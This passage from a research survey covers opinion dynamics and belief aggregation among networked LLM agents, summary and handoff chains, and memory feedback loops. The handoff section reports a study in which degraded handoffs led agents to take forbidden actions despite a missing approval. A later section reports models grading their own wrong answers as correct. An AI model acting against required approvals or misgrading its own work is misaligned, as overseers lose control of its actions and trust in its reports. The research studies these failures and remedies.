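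The result doesn't show that the judge counted the reports as five pieces of evidence. Single agents that had seen only the feed already accepted most of the rumours, so the judge might have done the same without any reports. A comparison with a judge that received the feed and one report would show how much the agreement among the reports mattered.

But the experiment does show that an agent with access to the history may still not use it to correct a mistake. The judge had enough information to notice that five reports relied on the same set of posts, and that those posts didn't settle the question. In the log-linear model's terms, such a judge can behave like an agent with imperfect recall even though its context contains the full feed. A bank that attaches the credit-rating report to its workers' summaries would give the lead the missing history, but the lead would still have to check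 the predictions against the report.

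## Language models that exchange opinions over many rounds

Agents can also discuss a question for many rounds, reading opinions that their own earlier messages helped to shape. DeGroot's rule and the log-linear rule both describe this situation. If language models followed such a rule, a designer could calculate how long a discussion will take and what opinions the agents will end with. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models do follow such a rule, mostly using DeGroot's.

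### Agreement at the predicted speed, in the wrong place

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, collected 764 discussions among 20 agents, most of them built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent started as a passionate supporter, a passionate opponent or a neutral observer of a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In each of 80 rounds, it read its own last message and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. The prompt also stated how much weight the agent should give its own opinion (0.60 or 0.80) and the others'. A separate language model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

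Under DeGroot's rule, disagreement shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each round, and this factor depends only on the weights. If two agents each give 80% of the weight to their own opinion and 20% to the other's, the gap between them shrinks to 60% of its size every round. In a larger network, the factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, $\lambda_2$. The time in which disagreement halves is

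$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|},$$

which is 1.4 rounds for the pair. The rule also predicts the final opinion, as an average of the starting opinions that gives more weight to agents whose messages reach more of the network.

The agents reached agreement about as fast as the formula predicts, but not on the opinion it predicts. In 315 discussions, the forecast of the final opinion had a typical error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast fell in the correct class (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

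This comparison was a weak test of whether starting opinions matter. The researchers drew each agent's stance at random, so the average of 20 stances was usually within about 0.1 of neutral, and so was the forecast. The error mainly shows that groups did not end near neutral. Another 150 discussions are more informative because they started with a large majority on one side. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could end up against it. In discussions of veganism, the bias was in favour.

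The speeds may also match in large part because the prompts told the agents what weights to use. When Yazici and colleagues removed the weights from the prompts, the final disagreement doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165.

A small change to DeGroot's rule would explain both results. Suppose every agent mixes the weighted average with a slight pull towards an opinion $b$ that all agents share:

$$x_{i,t+1} = (1-\lambda)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_{j,t} + \lambda b.$$

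The term $\lambda b$ is the same for every agent, so it cancels out of the difference between any two agents' opinions and has little effect on how fast they agree. If $\lambda_2$ is 0.8 and the pull toward $b$ has a weight of 3%, disagreement halves in 2.7 rounds, compared with 3.1 without the pull. But after 80 rounds, the starting opinions make up only 9% of the group's opinion, and $b$ makes up the rest.

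### A pull towards a built-in opinion

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for such a pull directly. They simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents, using three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). For each model and topic, they fitted eight formulas to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. The formulas combined up to four influences: neighbours' opinions, attachment to one's starting opinion, a preference for like-minded neighbours, and a pull towards a fixed opinion. Without the preference for like-minded neighbours, the fullest formula is

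$$z_{i,t+1} = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,z_{i,t} + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\,\bar z_{i,t} + \lambda_0\,z_{i,0} + \lambda_b\,b,$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is an agent's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, $\bar z_{i,t}$ is its neighbours' average, and the four weights sum to one.

The pull made by far the largest difference, reducing the cumulative error in the group's average opinion over a discussion by as much as 88%. Attachment to starting opinions and a preference for like-minded agents added little.

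| Model and topic | Error of DeGroot's rule | Error with a pull and attachment to the starting opinion | Error of the same formula without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 1.558 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 1.371 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, climate change | 1.266 | 0.559 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 1.368 | 1.033 | 1.077 |

The pull can be strong. For Llama on gun control, the fitted weights were 67% on an agent's current opinion, 29% on a fixed opinion of 0.85, 4% on its starting opinion and 0.4% on its neighbours' opinions. With these weights, an agent that starts at −1, completely opposed, settles at about 0.64, and one that starts at +1 settles at 0.87. Across all models and topics, the neighbours' weight ranged from 0.4% to 17%.

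The small fitted weights are better evidence that neighbours have little influence than the last column of the table, which is based on the group's average opinion. When agents average with one another in a balanced network, some move up and others down, and the group's average stays the same. A formula that ignores neighbours can therefore predict this average well even if agents influence one another strongly.

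Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may combine several causes. The program reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post, which may have reduced the influence of neighbours. The scoring method, which compared each post with a text for the position and a text against it, could also create an apparent pull. It matched the researchers' own ratings less reliably for sceptical posts than for strongly supportive ones. Until an agent's first post, the researchers scored its instructions instead, so any systematic difference in score between instructions and posts would also look like a pull.

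### A small group and a neutral topic

DeGroot's rule did much better in a study that avoided controversial topics. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents "What kind of person is Noah?", about an invented person. Each agent started with a different stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and read all the others' messages for 20 rounds. The researchers scored the messages with a sentiment classifier, then fitted DeGroot weights to the scores.

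| Model behind all five agents | Error left after the best DeGroot fit |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 |

DeepSeek's agents followed the rule almost exactly, and Mistral's did not. But this test was much easier to pass than the one by Yazici and colleagues, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing the discussion they tested them on. Almost any averaging rule will also have a small error if the group agrees early and then stops changing its opinions. The five agents' starting opinions covered every stance from one extreme to the other, so a drift towards a built-in opinion can look like trust in whichever agent already held it.

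The weights are hard to interpret. In a group of five different models, the fit gave DeepSeek's own opinion no weight and Qwen's 76%. When the prompts also included each agent's starting opinion, DeepSeek's own opinion got 34% and Qwen's got none. The change in prompts may explain some of the difference, but swings this large suggest that 20 rounds are too few to estimate how much weight each model gives each opinion.

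The three studies differ in so many ways that their results don't directly contradict one another:

| | Yazici and colleagues | Probine and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Length | 80 rounds | About 10 time steps | 20 rounds |
| Topic | Real controversies | Real controversies | An invented person |
| Assigned stance | Stated at the start | Repeated before every post | Stated at the start |
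| Weights | Written in the prompt | Fitted, then tested on other discussions | Fitted to the same discussion |
| Scoring | Another language model | Similarity to texts for and against | Sentiment classifier |

The topic and the number of rounds probably matter most. A model is less likely to have a strong opinion about a stranger named Noah than about vaccines. A weak pull also changes opinions very little in a single round, so a formula fitted to one-round changes can seem accurate and still give the wrong outcome after 80 rounds.

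### Influence that the program imposes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that a network shows only which messages an agent could read, not which ones influence it. They calculate a "realized influence" for each pair of agents from whether one can read the other's messages, how central the other is in the network, and a setting called attention width. The narrower the attention, the more an agent's influence weights concentrate on the most central sources.

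The program calculates this influence from the network rather than measuring it from the models' behaviour. It then adds other agents' messages to the prompt, starting with the most influential, until they account for 90% of the total influence. Attention width is a setting of the program and does not change anything inside the language model. The researchers did estimate one quantity from the agents' behaviour, which was how strongly each agent held on to its own starting estimate.

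A weighted average based on these inputs predicted the outcome fairly well. In a test where agents exchanged numerical estimates, it explained 74% of the variation in the groups' final estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average of the starting estimates. The researchers had placed a stubborn agent with a wrong estimate at the centre of the network, so much of the variation was probably between groups that saw little except this agent's messages and groups that saw everyone's. Still, the result suggests averaging can describe agents reasonably well when they exchange numbers and have no opinion of their own about the answer.

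The same calculation shows how little evidence an agreement may contain. If agent $i$'s starting estimate ends up with a share $q_i$ in the group's answer, and the estimates are independent and equally reliable, the answer is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

independent estimates. If one agent supplies half of the answer and two others supply a quarter each, that is 2.7. In a network of 12 agents with a few well-connected hubs, the calculated value was 3.0 with narrow attention and 9.8 with wide attention. A bank that saw twelve agents agree after a long discussion could therefore overestimate their evidence by a factor of four, even if each had started from a different document.

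### Agents without a memory

DeGroot's rule assumes that an agent carries its opinion from one round to the next. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) tested whether language models do this. Five GPT-4o agents repeatedly gave probabilities for several categories in a task about gender stereotypes at work. The prompt included the other agents' average answer in some rounds but not in others. Liu measured how far each new answer moved from the agent's previous one.

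When the prompt included the others' average, answers moved by 0.046 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Without it, they moved by 0.116, close to the 0.12 of agents that never communicated. The effect disappeared as soon as the prompt no longer included the information, and it didn't build up over ten rounds. When the prompt included the information in every round, the movement fell from 0.438 to 0.001. Liu concludes that the influence depends only on the current prompt, which contradicts the gradual build-up in DeGroot's model.

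The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because a language model that starts from a new prompt each time has no memory except that prompt. DeGroot's rule needs only the latest opinions, so the model can follow it if the program supplies them. If the program removes them, the model can't follow any rule that depends on them. DeGroot's rule would also predict the steady convergence under continuous exposure, as Liu acknowledges.

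The comparison is also flawed because the message with the others' average repeated the agent's own previous answer, so some of the stability may come from agents copying their own previous answers. Liu proposes a control that repeats only the agent's own answer, but has not yet run it. The two results on the timing of the effect come from ten repetitions each.

Imperfect recall in agents like these is the programmer's choice. Yazici and colleagues put only the latest messages into each prompt. Probine and colleagues also gave each agent a running list of its own earlier justifications, so their agents had some history, although the fitted formulas don't include it.

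### Beliefs that drift in translation

A program can also store each agent's belief as a number and use the language model only to write and read messages. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a debate about whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. The program turns an agent's probability into a phrase such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and a language model writes a comment expressing that view. In a second call, the model reads the comment and estimates how strongly it supports the railway. Ordinary code then updates the listeners' probabilities.

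The program records what each speaker believed and what the listeners understood, so the researchers could compare the two. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97, but each model distorted the beliefs in its own way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, listeners understood a belief of 0.35 as 0.24.

These distortions added up. In one experiment, 20 agents whose beliefs averaged 0.50 gave almost full weight to what they heard, so they should have settled on a shared belief near 0.50.

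| Model that wrote and read the comments | Distortion | Final shared belief in the railway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Exaggerates both sides | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Exaggerates both sides | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exaggerates support for roads | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shifts every comment towards roads | 0.01 |

If a model exaggerates both sides equally, the errors largely cancel out. But an error in one direction accumulates, because listeners pass on the distorted belief and the model distorts it again. With Llama, an evenly divided group became 99% certain without any evidence. This overconfidence didn't come from two reports with a common source.

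Akbar and colleagues first corrected each model's tendency to state overconfident probabilities. That correction treats both sides alike, so it can't remove an error that favors one side. The experiment measured writing and reading together, so it can't show whether the distortion came from one or the other. Stubborn agents were much less affected because they kept returning to their starting beliefs.

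### A prior that returns every round

The stubborn agents' behaviour comes from a formula that suggests one way to understand the pull towards a fixed opinion. The program stores an agent's evidence for the railway as a count $\alpha$, which starts at $\alpha_0$, and updates it after each comment:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha_0 + 0.7\,(\alpha-\alpha_0) + e,$$

where $e$ is the support that the listener found in the comment. A second count does the same for the roads, and the belief is the railway's share of the total. Evidence from comments fades by 30% with every update, but the prior $\alpha_0$ returns at full strength. Without this fading, the group ends up in agreement. With it, stubborn agents keep disagreeing indefinitely.

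Language models may do something similar without any such formula. In each call, the same trained model, with the same leanings, reads the latest opinions. Those opinions already include its leanings from earlier rounds, so the model would in effect add its prior again each time. This is an interpretation that none of these experiments tests directly.

In log-odds, the idea looks like this. Let $L_t$ be the belief that all agents share after round $t$, $S$ the sum of the weights they give to the latest beliefs, and $p$ the log-odds of the model's prior:

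$$L_{t+1} = S\,L_t + p.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 in base-2 log-odds, a mild preference of 59%. If $S$ is 1, agents that start undecided reach 97% after ten rounds, and their certainty keeps growing. If $S$ is 0.8, they settle at $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$, or 85%, wherever they started. The settled opinions of Probine and colleagues' agents look more like the second case, so a repeated prior can explain the pull only if agents also discount the opinions they read. Counting the prior again each round is the same error as counting a shared prior once per agent.

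The interpretation fits the reversals on Bitcoin and the success of formulas that leave out neighbours. But the agents in those studies were playing roles, so a model that drifts away from "I absolutely love Bitcoin" may be dropping an extreme role instead of updating a belief. The railway debate shows another possible cause, since its groups drifted even though the models had little reason to prefer either side and the program stored the beliefs. A useful comparison would be to show agents only their own last answer. If they still drifted, other agents' messages could not be the cause of that drift.

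### Averages of probabilities and of log-odds

None of these studies shows whether agents combine beliefs in log-linear form. For two reports of 0.9 and 0.5 with equal weights, DeGroot's rule gives 0.70 and the log-linear rule gives 0.75.

Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires precise scores, but those in Yazici and colleagues' study had only seven levels, 0.17 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over many messages would reduce random errors. A more serious problem is that a sentiment score of 0.9 means that a message sounds very favourable, not that its author considers something 90% likely. If scores happened to rise in proportion to the author's log-odds, averaging them would be the same as averaging log-odds, and a good fit of DeGroot's rule would be evidence for the log-linear rule.

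The fits described above all use opinion scores, numerical estimates or chosen answers, and none estimates weights on the log-odds of agents that talk over many rounds. Shao and colleagues fitted log-odds weights, but for models that read six reports once. Akbar and colleagues mention *Belief Engine*, a system in which code, rather than the language model, adds up evidence in log-odds.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, came close to the right set-up. Their 48 agents judged statements about medicines as correct, incorrect or neither over ten rounds. The researchers treated the probabilities that the model gave to the three answers as its belief. But each agent learned only how many neighbours had chosen each answer, not how sure they were. The researchers tried to predict an agent's next answer from its current answer and the shares of the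 group that had chosen each one. This formula reproduced the group's level of agreement well, but in groups of different models, predicting an individual agent's answer also required knowing which agent it was.

### A test of the log-linear rule

A direct test would need at least three possible answers, because with only two, the assumptions behind the log-linear rule don't determine its form. It would also need private evidence of known strength. For example, researchers could tell an agent that an invented firm pays its suppliers late, and that 60% of firms that later default pay late, compared with 30% of those that restructure and 15% of those that repay. This evidence favours default over repayment by 4:1 and over restructuring by 2:1.

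Agents would state a probability for each answer and pass on nothing else. For each pair of answers, the researchers would then fit

$$L_{i,t+1} = c + a_{ii}L_{i,t} + \sum_{j} a_{ij}L_{j,t} + g\,\Lambda_{i,t+1},$$

where the sum runs over the other agents, $\Lambda$ is the strength of the new private evidence, $g$ shows whether the agent counts that evidence in full, and $c$ is any constant pull. If the log-linear rule holds, the same weights must work for every pair of answers and in discussions that the researchers did not use for the fit. Swapping the names of the answers would show whether $c$ comes from a preference for a particular answer.

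In a free discussion, agents soon hold similar beliefs, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. The researchers should therefore write some of the reports themselves. They could also choose reports for which the rules disagree by much more than 0.05. Suppose that one report gives default, restructuring and repayment 60%, 20% and 20%, and that an agent weights it equally with a second one:

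| Second report (default, restructuring, repayment) | Default against repayment, log-linear rule | Default against repayment, DeGroot's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 5%, 80%, 15% | 1:1 | 1.9:1 |

Both versions of the second report favour repayment over default by 3:1, so only DeGroot's rule gives different results in the two rows.

To find the sum of the weights, the researchers could show an agent reports that all agree with its own last belief. They would have to do so at several levels of confidence, because at a single level, a repeated prior can look the same as weights that sum to more than one:

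| Log-odds in all reports (base 2) | Weights sum to one | Weights sum to one, plus a prior of 0.5 | Weights sum to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Weights that sum to more than one can be correct. If agents with independent evidence all hear one another, unit weights are right for the first exchange, but using them in later rounds counts the same evidence again. The researchers would therefore have to estimate the weights separately for each round and compare the agents' stated probabilities with the exact ones, which they can calculate because they wrote the evidence. If confidence kept rising after the first exchange and $c$ was zero, the agents would be double counting.

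## Summaries written from earlier summaries

In a simple chain, each agent starts from its predecessor's summary, adds what it finds, and writes a summary for the next agent. The chain has no loops, unlike a discussion, where an agent's own messages can come back to it through other agents. A single agent that repeatedly compacts its context forms the same kind of chain.

According to the log-linear rule, a chain loses nothing by forgetting its history. If each agent gives the inherited belief a weight of 1 and its new evidence is independent, the log-odds after $t$ agents are

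$$L_t = L_0 + \Lambda_1 + \Lambda_2 + \dots + \Lambda_t,$$

which is what one agent with the full record would get. But this requires every summary to give a probability for every possible answer, and written summaries rarely do.

Suppose eight agents each review one year of a firm's records, and each year's evidence favors fraud by 2:1. Starting from even odds, one agent with all the records would reach 4:1 after two years and 256:1 after eight. Now suppose each agent sees only its own year and the previous agent's summary, and mentions fraud in its own summary only if it is at least 80% likely. The first agent reaches 2:1, or 67%, and leaves fraud out. The second starts again from even odds and does the same, as do all the others. The last agent also ends at 2:1, so the chain loses nearly all the evidence even though no agent is ever overconfident.

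### Eight lives in a hidden world

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts an operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one other move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent has to work all this out, and its score is the number of marks it reaches, from 0 to 5.

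Each sequence lasted eight attempts, which Liu calls lives. The starting situation changed every time, so a memorised route was useless but a rule remained valid. Four kinds of sequence differed in what they passed on:

- *Memory.* One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- *Record relay.* A new agent plays each life and receives the full record of earlier screens and actions.
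- *Compaction relay.* A new agent plays each life from a note of at most 300 characters. The writer of the note can read the full record.
- *Relay.* The note has the same limit, but its writer has seen only the previous note and one life.

The table shows average scores for single lives with no information, for lives 5 to 8 of two kinds of sequence, and for single lives with a note from the game's designer stating the rules in 300 characters or fewer.

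| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Share of learning lost in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

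All six models learned less in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. The models scored high when given the designer's note, which shows that they can follow the rules once they have them and that 300 characters are enough to state the rules.

### Rewriting the note from the record

Let $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ be the scores for memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay. The loss splits into three parts:

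$$M-R = (M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R).$$

Liu ran all four sequences on the ten games where each of three models had lost the most.

| Part of the loss, in marks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent ($M-F$) | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing the record once ($F-C$) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Writing each note from the last one ($C-R$) | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |

Letting the writer read the full record therefore removed 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the largest measured losses are partly due to chance. Across all 56 games, access to the record recovered 0.39 marks (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or 61%.

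Liu's comparison between the two kinds of note is the closest test so far of how much access to the history matters, because only the writer's access differs. The next agent gets 300 characters either way and plays the same starting situations. In Zhang and colleagues' document review, by contrast, required delegation took away the lead's history but also divided the documents among workers.

The notes show why giving the writer the record helps. In ordinary relays, Sol's next note kept a correct fact 89% of the time but added a fact missing from the previous one only 14% of the time. On a set of mostly high-loss games, Sol's late notes stated 47% of the facts correctly when the writer had the record and 24% when it did not. As in the fraud example, an observation can be too weak to mention by itself but decisive when combined with a later one.

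Changing the instructions for writing notes had little effect on the score. On its ten worst games, Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes have room for raw observations.

The agents mainly lost content when they wrote summaries from earlier summaries. Some notes contained false rules, and Sol repeated a wrong fact in the next note 60% of the time. But only 6% of the facts in Sol's late notes were wrong. The agents gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether they were overconfident about the rules they stated.

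### When a summary is the better choice

A long history has a cost too, since models become less accurate as their context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this cost against what a summary loses. Let $\varepsilon(c,b)$ be the probability that an agent fails at a step when its context holds $c$ tokens and its budget for reasoning is $b$. They measure failure as $g(c,b) = -\log(1-\varepsilon(c,b))$, using natural logarithms, so that the losses from successive steps add up. The loss from a handoff is

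$$h = G_M - G_H + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[g(c_0+|H|+ki,\,b) - g(c_0+s+ki,\,b)\big].$$

Here $G_M$ is the total loss over the next $m$ steps when the agent starts from the summary, and $G_H$ is the total loss over the same steps when it starts from the full history. The task description has $c_0$ tokens, the history has $|H|$, the summary has $s$, and each step adds $k$. The sum is the accuracy the agent should gain just from having less to read. Adding it back isolates the loss caused by content missing from the summary.

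In the experiment, an agent kept a running balance over a list of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by number. Over five transactions, starting from a note reduced the total loss by about 0.146. The shorter context alone should have reduced it by 0.172, so missing content increased the loss by 0.026. Errors in the balance copied into the note added 0.010. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval for the combined increase of −0.10 to 0.18.

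If $g$ rises by $\lambda$ with every token and the agents hand over after each step, a chain beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

$$\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

With $h = 0.02$, $\lambda = 0.000005$, summaries of 300 tokens and steps of 400 tokens, the break-even point is 21.5 steps, so the chain is more accurate from 22 steps onwards. If a long context doesn't reduce accuracy, the chain is never more accurate.

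Anchan and Sen tested the full model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a chain that handed over every five transactions. From separate measurements of the two costs, they predicted that the chain would win from 10 transactions onwards. They tested only longer lists, where it did win:

| Transactions | Single agent: correct final balance | Chain: correct final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
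| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Summaries did well here because the writer knew what the next agent would need. It had instructions to include the balance, any open holds and the last twelve transactions. In Liu's games, nobody knew which observations would matter, and the full record was still short enough for a new agent to use well. A summary is therefore the better choice when the history is long enough to cause mistakes and the writer can tell what the next agent will need.

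An ideal reader can never do worse with the full history than with a summary. The loss from using the summary is $I(Y;H\mid M)$, the information about the answer $Y$ that the history $H$ adds to the summary $M$. Anchan and Sen take this measure from Ao and colleagues and treat their own $h$ as analogous to it, because $h$ describes how an actual model performs. The loss is zero in the chain that passes on complete beliefs but positive in the fraud example.

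The value of a history also depends on which model produced it. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model in the middle of coding tasks. The second model always had the edited files, along with the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it, or neither. The table shows the share of the quality gap between the two models that switching closed.

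| Switch | Full record, Claude models | No record, Claude models | Full record, GPT models | No record, GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

The stronger model did better without the weaker one's record, perhaps because the record led it to continue mistakes it wouldn't have made on its own. A log-linear agent could account for this by giving less weight to a less reliable predecessor. The language models apparently gave the record too much weight.

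### Requirements that become suggestions

A summary can mention a fact without conveying its consequences. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a vendor summary before a deadline. A reviewer notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the vendor summary.

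Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such cases with six model configurations, all of which had correctly identified the obstacle at the start. They then varied the form of the handoff:

| Handoff | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the requirement directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
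| Compresses the text over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compresses it but keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail. The researchers designed several of the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement, and they simulated all the steps of repeated compression in a single model response. They also told the next agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so many forbidden actions followed from those instructions.

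Repairing the handoffs gave stronger evidence that wording matters. The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added back the stop status, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. Recognition of the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoff, cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the damaged handoff could still mislead an agent further down the chain.

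This fading doesn't fit the log-linear rule. If one agent gives "sending is allowed" a probability of zero, the merged probability stays at zero under any positive weights, because the rule multiplies probabilities. DeGroot's averaging does dilute a zero, since 0% and 80% average to 40%. But the chain here loses content, specifically the link between the missing approval and the ban on sending. The next agent may then be too sure that it can act, but Sun and colleagues did not ask for probabilities.

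### A summary carries a reading of the evidence

Calling the approval a formality is an interpretation, and the next agent may adopt it. The same can happen with evidence about a firm. Suppose 60% of firms that default pay their suppliers late beforehand, compared with 30% of other firms. A late payment then has a likelihood ratio of 2:1 and raises the probability of default from 20% to 33%. If an earlier summary wrongly gives the rate for other firms as 5%, the next agent will use a ratio of 12:1 and arrive at 75%, which is overconfident even though it 

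counted the payment only once.

*Contagious Misinterpretations* adds this kind of influence to log-linear learning. Agents share their beliefs $\mu$ and also their interpretations $\ell(s\mid\theta)$, meaning how likely they think each signal $s$ would be if the answer $\theta$ were true:

$$\ell_{i,t}(s\mid\theta) \propto \prod_j \ell_{j,t-1}(s\mid\theta)^{a'_{ij}}, \qquad \mu_{i,t}(\theta) \propto \ell_{i,t}(\omega_{i,t}\mid\theta)\prod_j \mu_{j,t-1}(\theta)^{a_{ij}}.$$

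The weights $a'_{ij}$ for interpretations can differ from the weights $a_{ij}$ for beliefs, and each set sums to one. Interpretations converge to a common version, and new evidence never corrects it.

In the paper's example, two communities judge whether a vaccine works from the share of severe cases that occur in vaccinated people. In both communities, 70% of people are vaccinated. In the first, vaccinated people also make up 70% of severe cases, so the vaccine has no effect there. In the second, they make up 30%, so the vaccine does protect people. The first community would expect 30% from an effective vaccine and 70% from an ineffective one. The second has more extreme standards and would expect 5% and 80%. It also has five eighths of the influence over beliefs and nine tenths over interpretations.

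The table gives the average evidence for "effective" in one severe case, measured in base-2 log-odds. The last column weights the communities by their influence over beliefs.

| What the communities share | First community | Second community | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −0.49 | +0.37 | +0.05 |
| Beliefs and interpretations | −1.94 | +0.41 | −0.47 |

When the two communities share only their beliefs, both eventually become certain that the vaccine works. When they share interpretations, both become certain that it doesn't, about ten times faster. The second community's demanding standard makes the first community's cases look like much stronger evidence against the vaccine.

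Both groups are overconfident, since neither answer is right for both communities. This happens even though no case is counted twice and no observation is lost. If there is a single true answer and every agent starts with the right interpretation, sharing interpretations can't improve learning and may harm it. If some agents misread their own data, sharing can correct them or spread the misreading, depending on whose interpretation has the most influence. An agent that passes on "30% of severe cases were vaccinated" instead of "the vaccine disappoints" at least lets its successor apply another standard.

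### Old answers that return as new records

A chain can also loop through a single agent's memory when the agent looks up old records and saves what it found as a new record. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* by planting an outdated claim in four memory systems and searching for it six times. In one version, the searches only read the memory. In the other, each search also added a reworded copy. Both versions then received the same verified correction.

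Across 190 questions, accuracy in all four systems was 98.4% after read-only searches and between 64.2% and 68.4% after searches that wrote copies. The copies still ranked high 30 searches later, although the agent had stopped adding new ones.

Double counting could produce this result, just as three copies of a credit-rating report could outweigh the parent company's guarantee. This is data incest again, with the agent's memory in place of a second tracker. But in some cases the copies also pushed the correction out of the search results. Between 32% and 36% of the answers were wrong, but only 20% to 23% repeated the old claim, so at least some of the errors were of another kind. The damage therefore includes lost content and may include overconfidence, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

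Their remedy keeps one record per source, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer verified evidence. Across versions with and without added copies, it raised average accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The model needed the correct replacement as well as the removal of copies and outdated records. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy reduced DeepSeek's accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The remedy also relied on source labels that the benchmark supplied.

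*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) has more direct evidence of overconfidence. Models graded their own answers before storing them, without seeing the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini 54%. An agent that later finds one of these answers also sees its favourable grade, which looks like a second opinion but comes from the model that wrote the answer.

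### An aggregator that changes what it summarises

The loop can also pass through a whole population. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and publishes a summary that people then use. Everyone starts with one independent, equally reliable estimate $p_i(0)$ of some quantity, and no further evidence arrives. The summary $a$ and the beliefs then follow an extended DeGroot rule:

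$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i p_i(t), \qquad p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}p_j(t) + \beta_i a(t).$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ describe whose beliefs the system learns from, $\beta_i$ is person $i$'s reliance on it, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight $i$ gives to $j$. A small $\rho$ means the system updates quickly.

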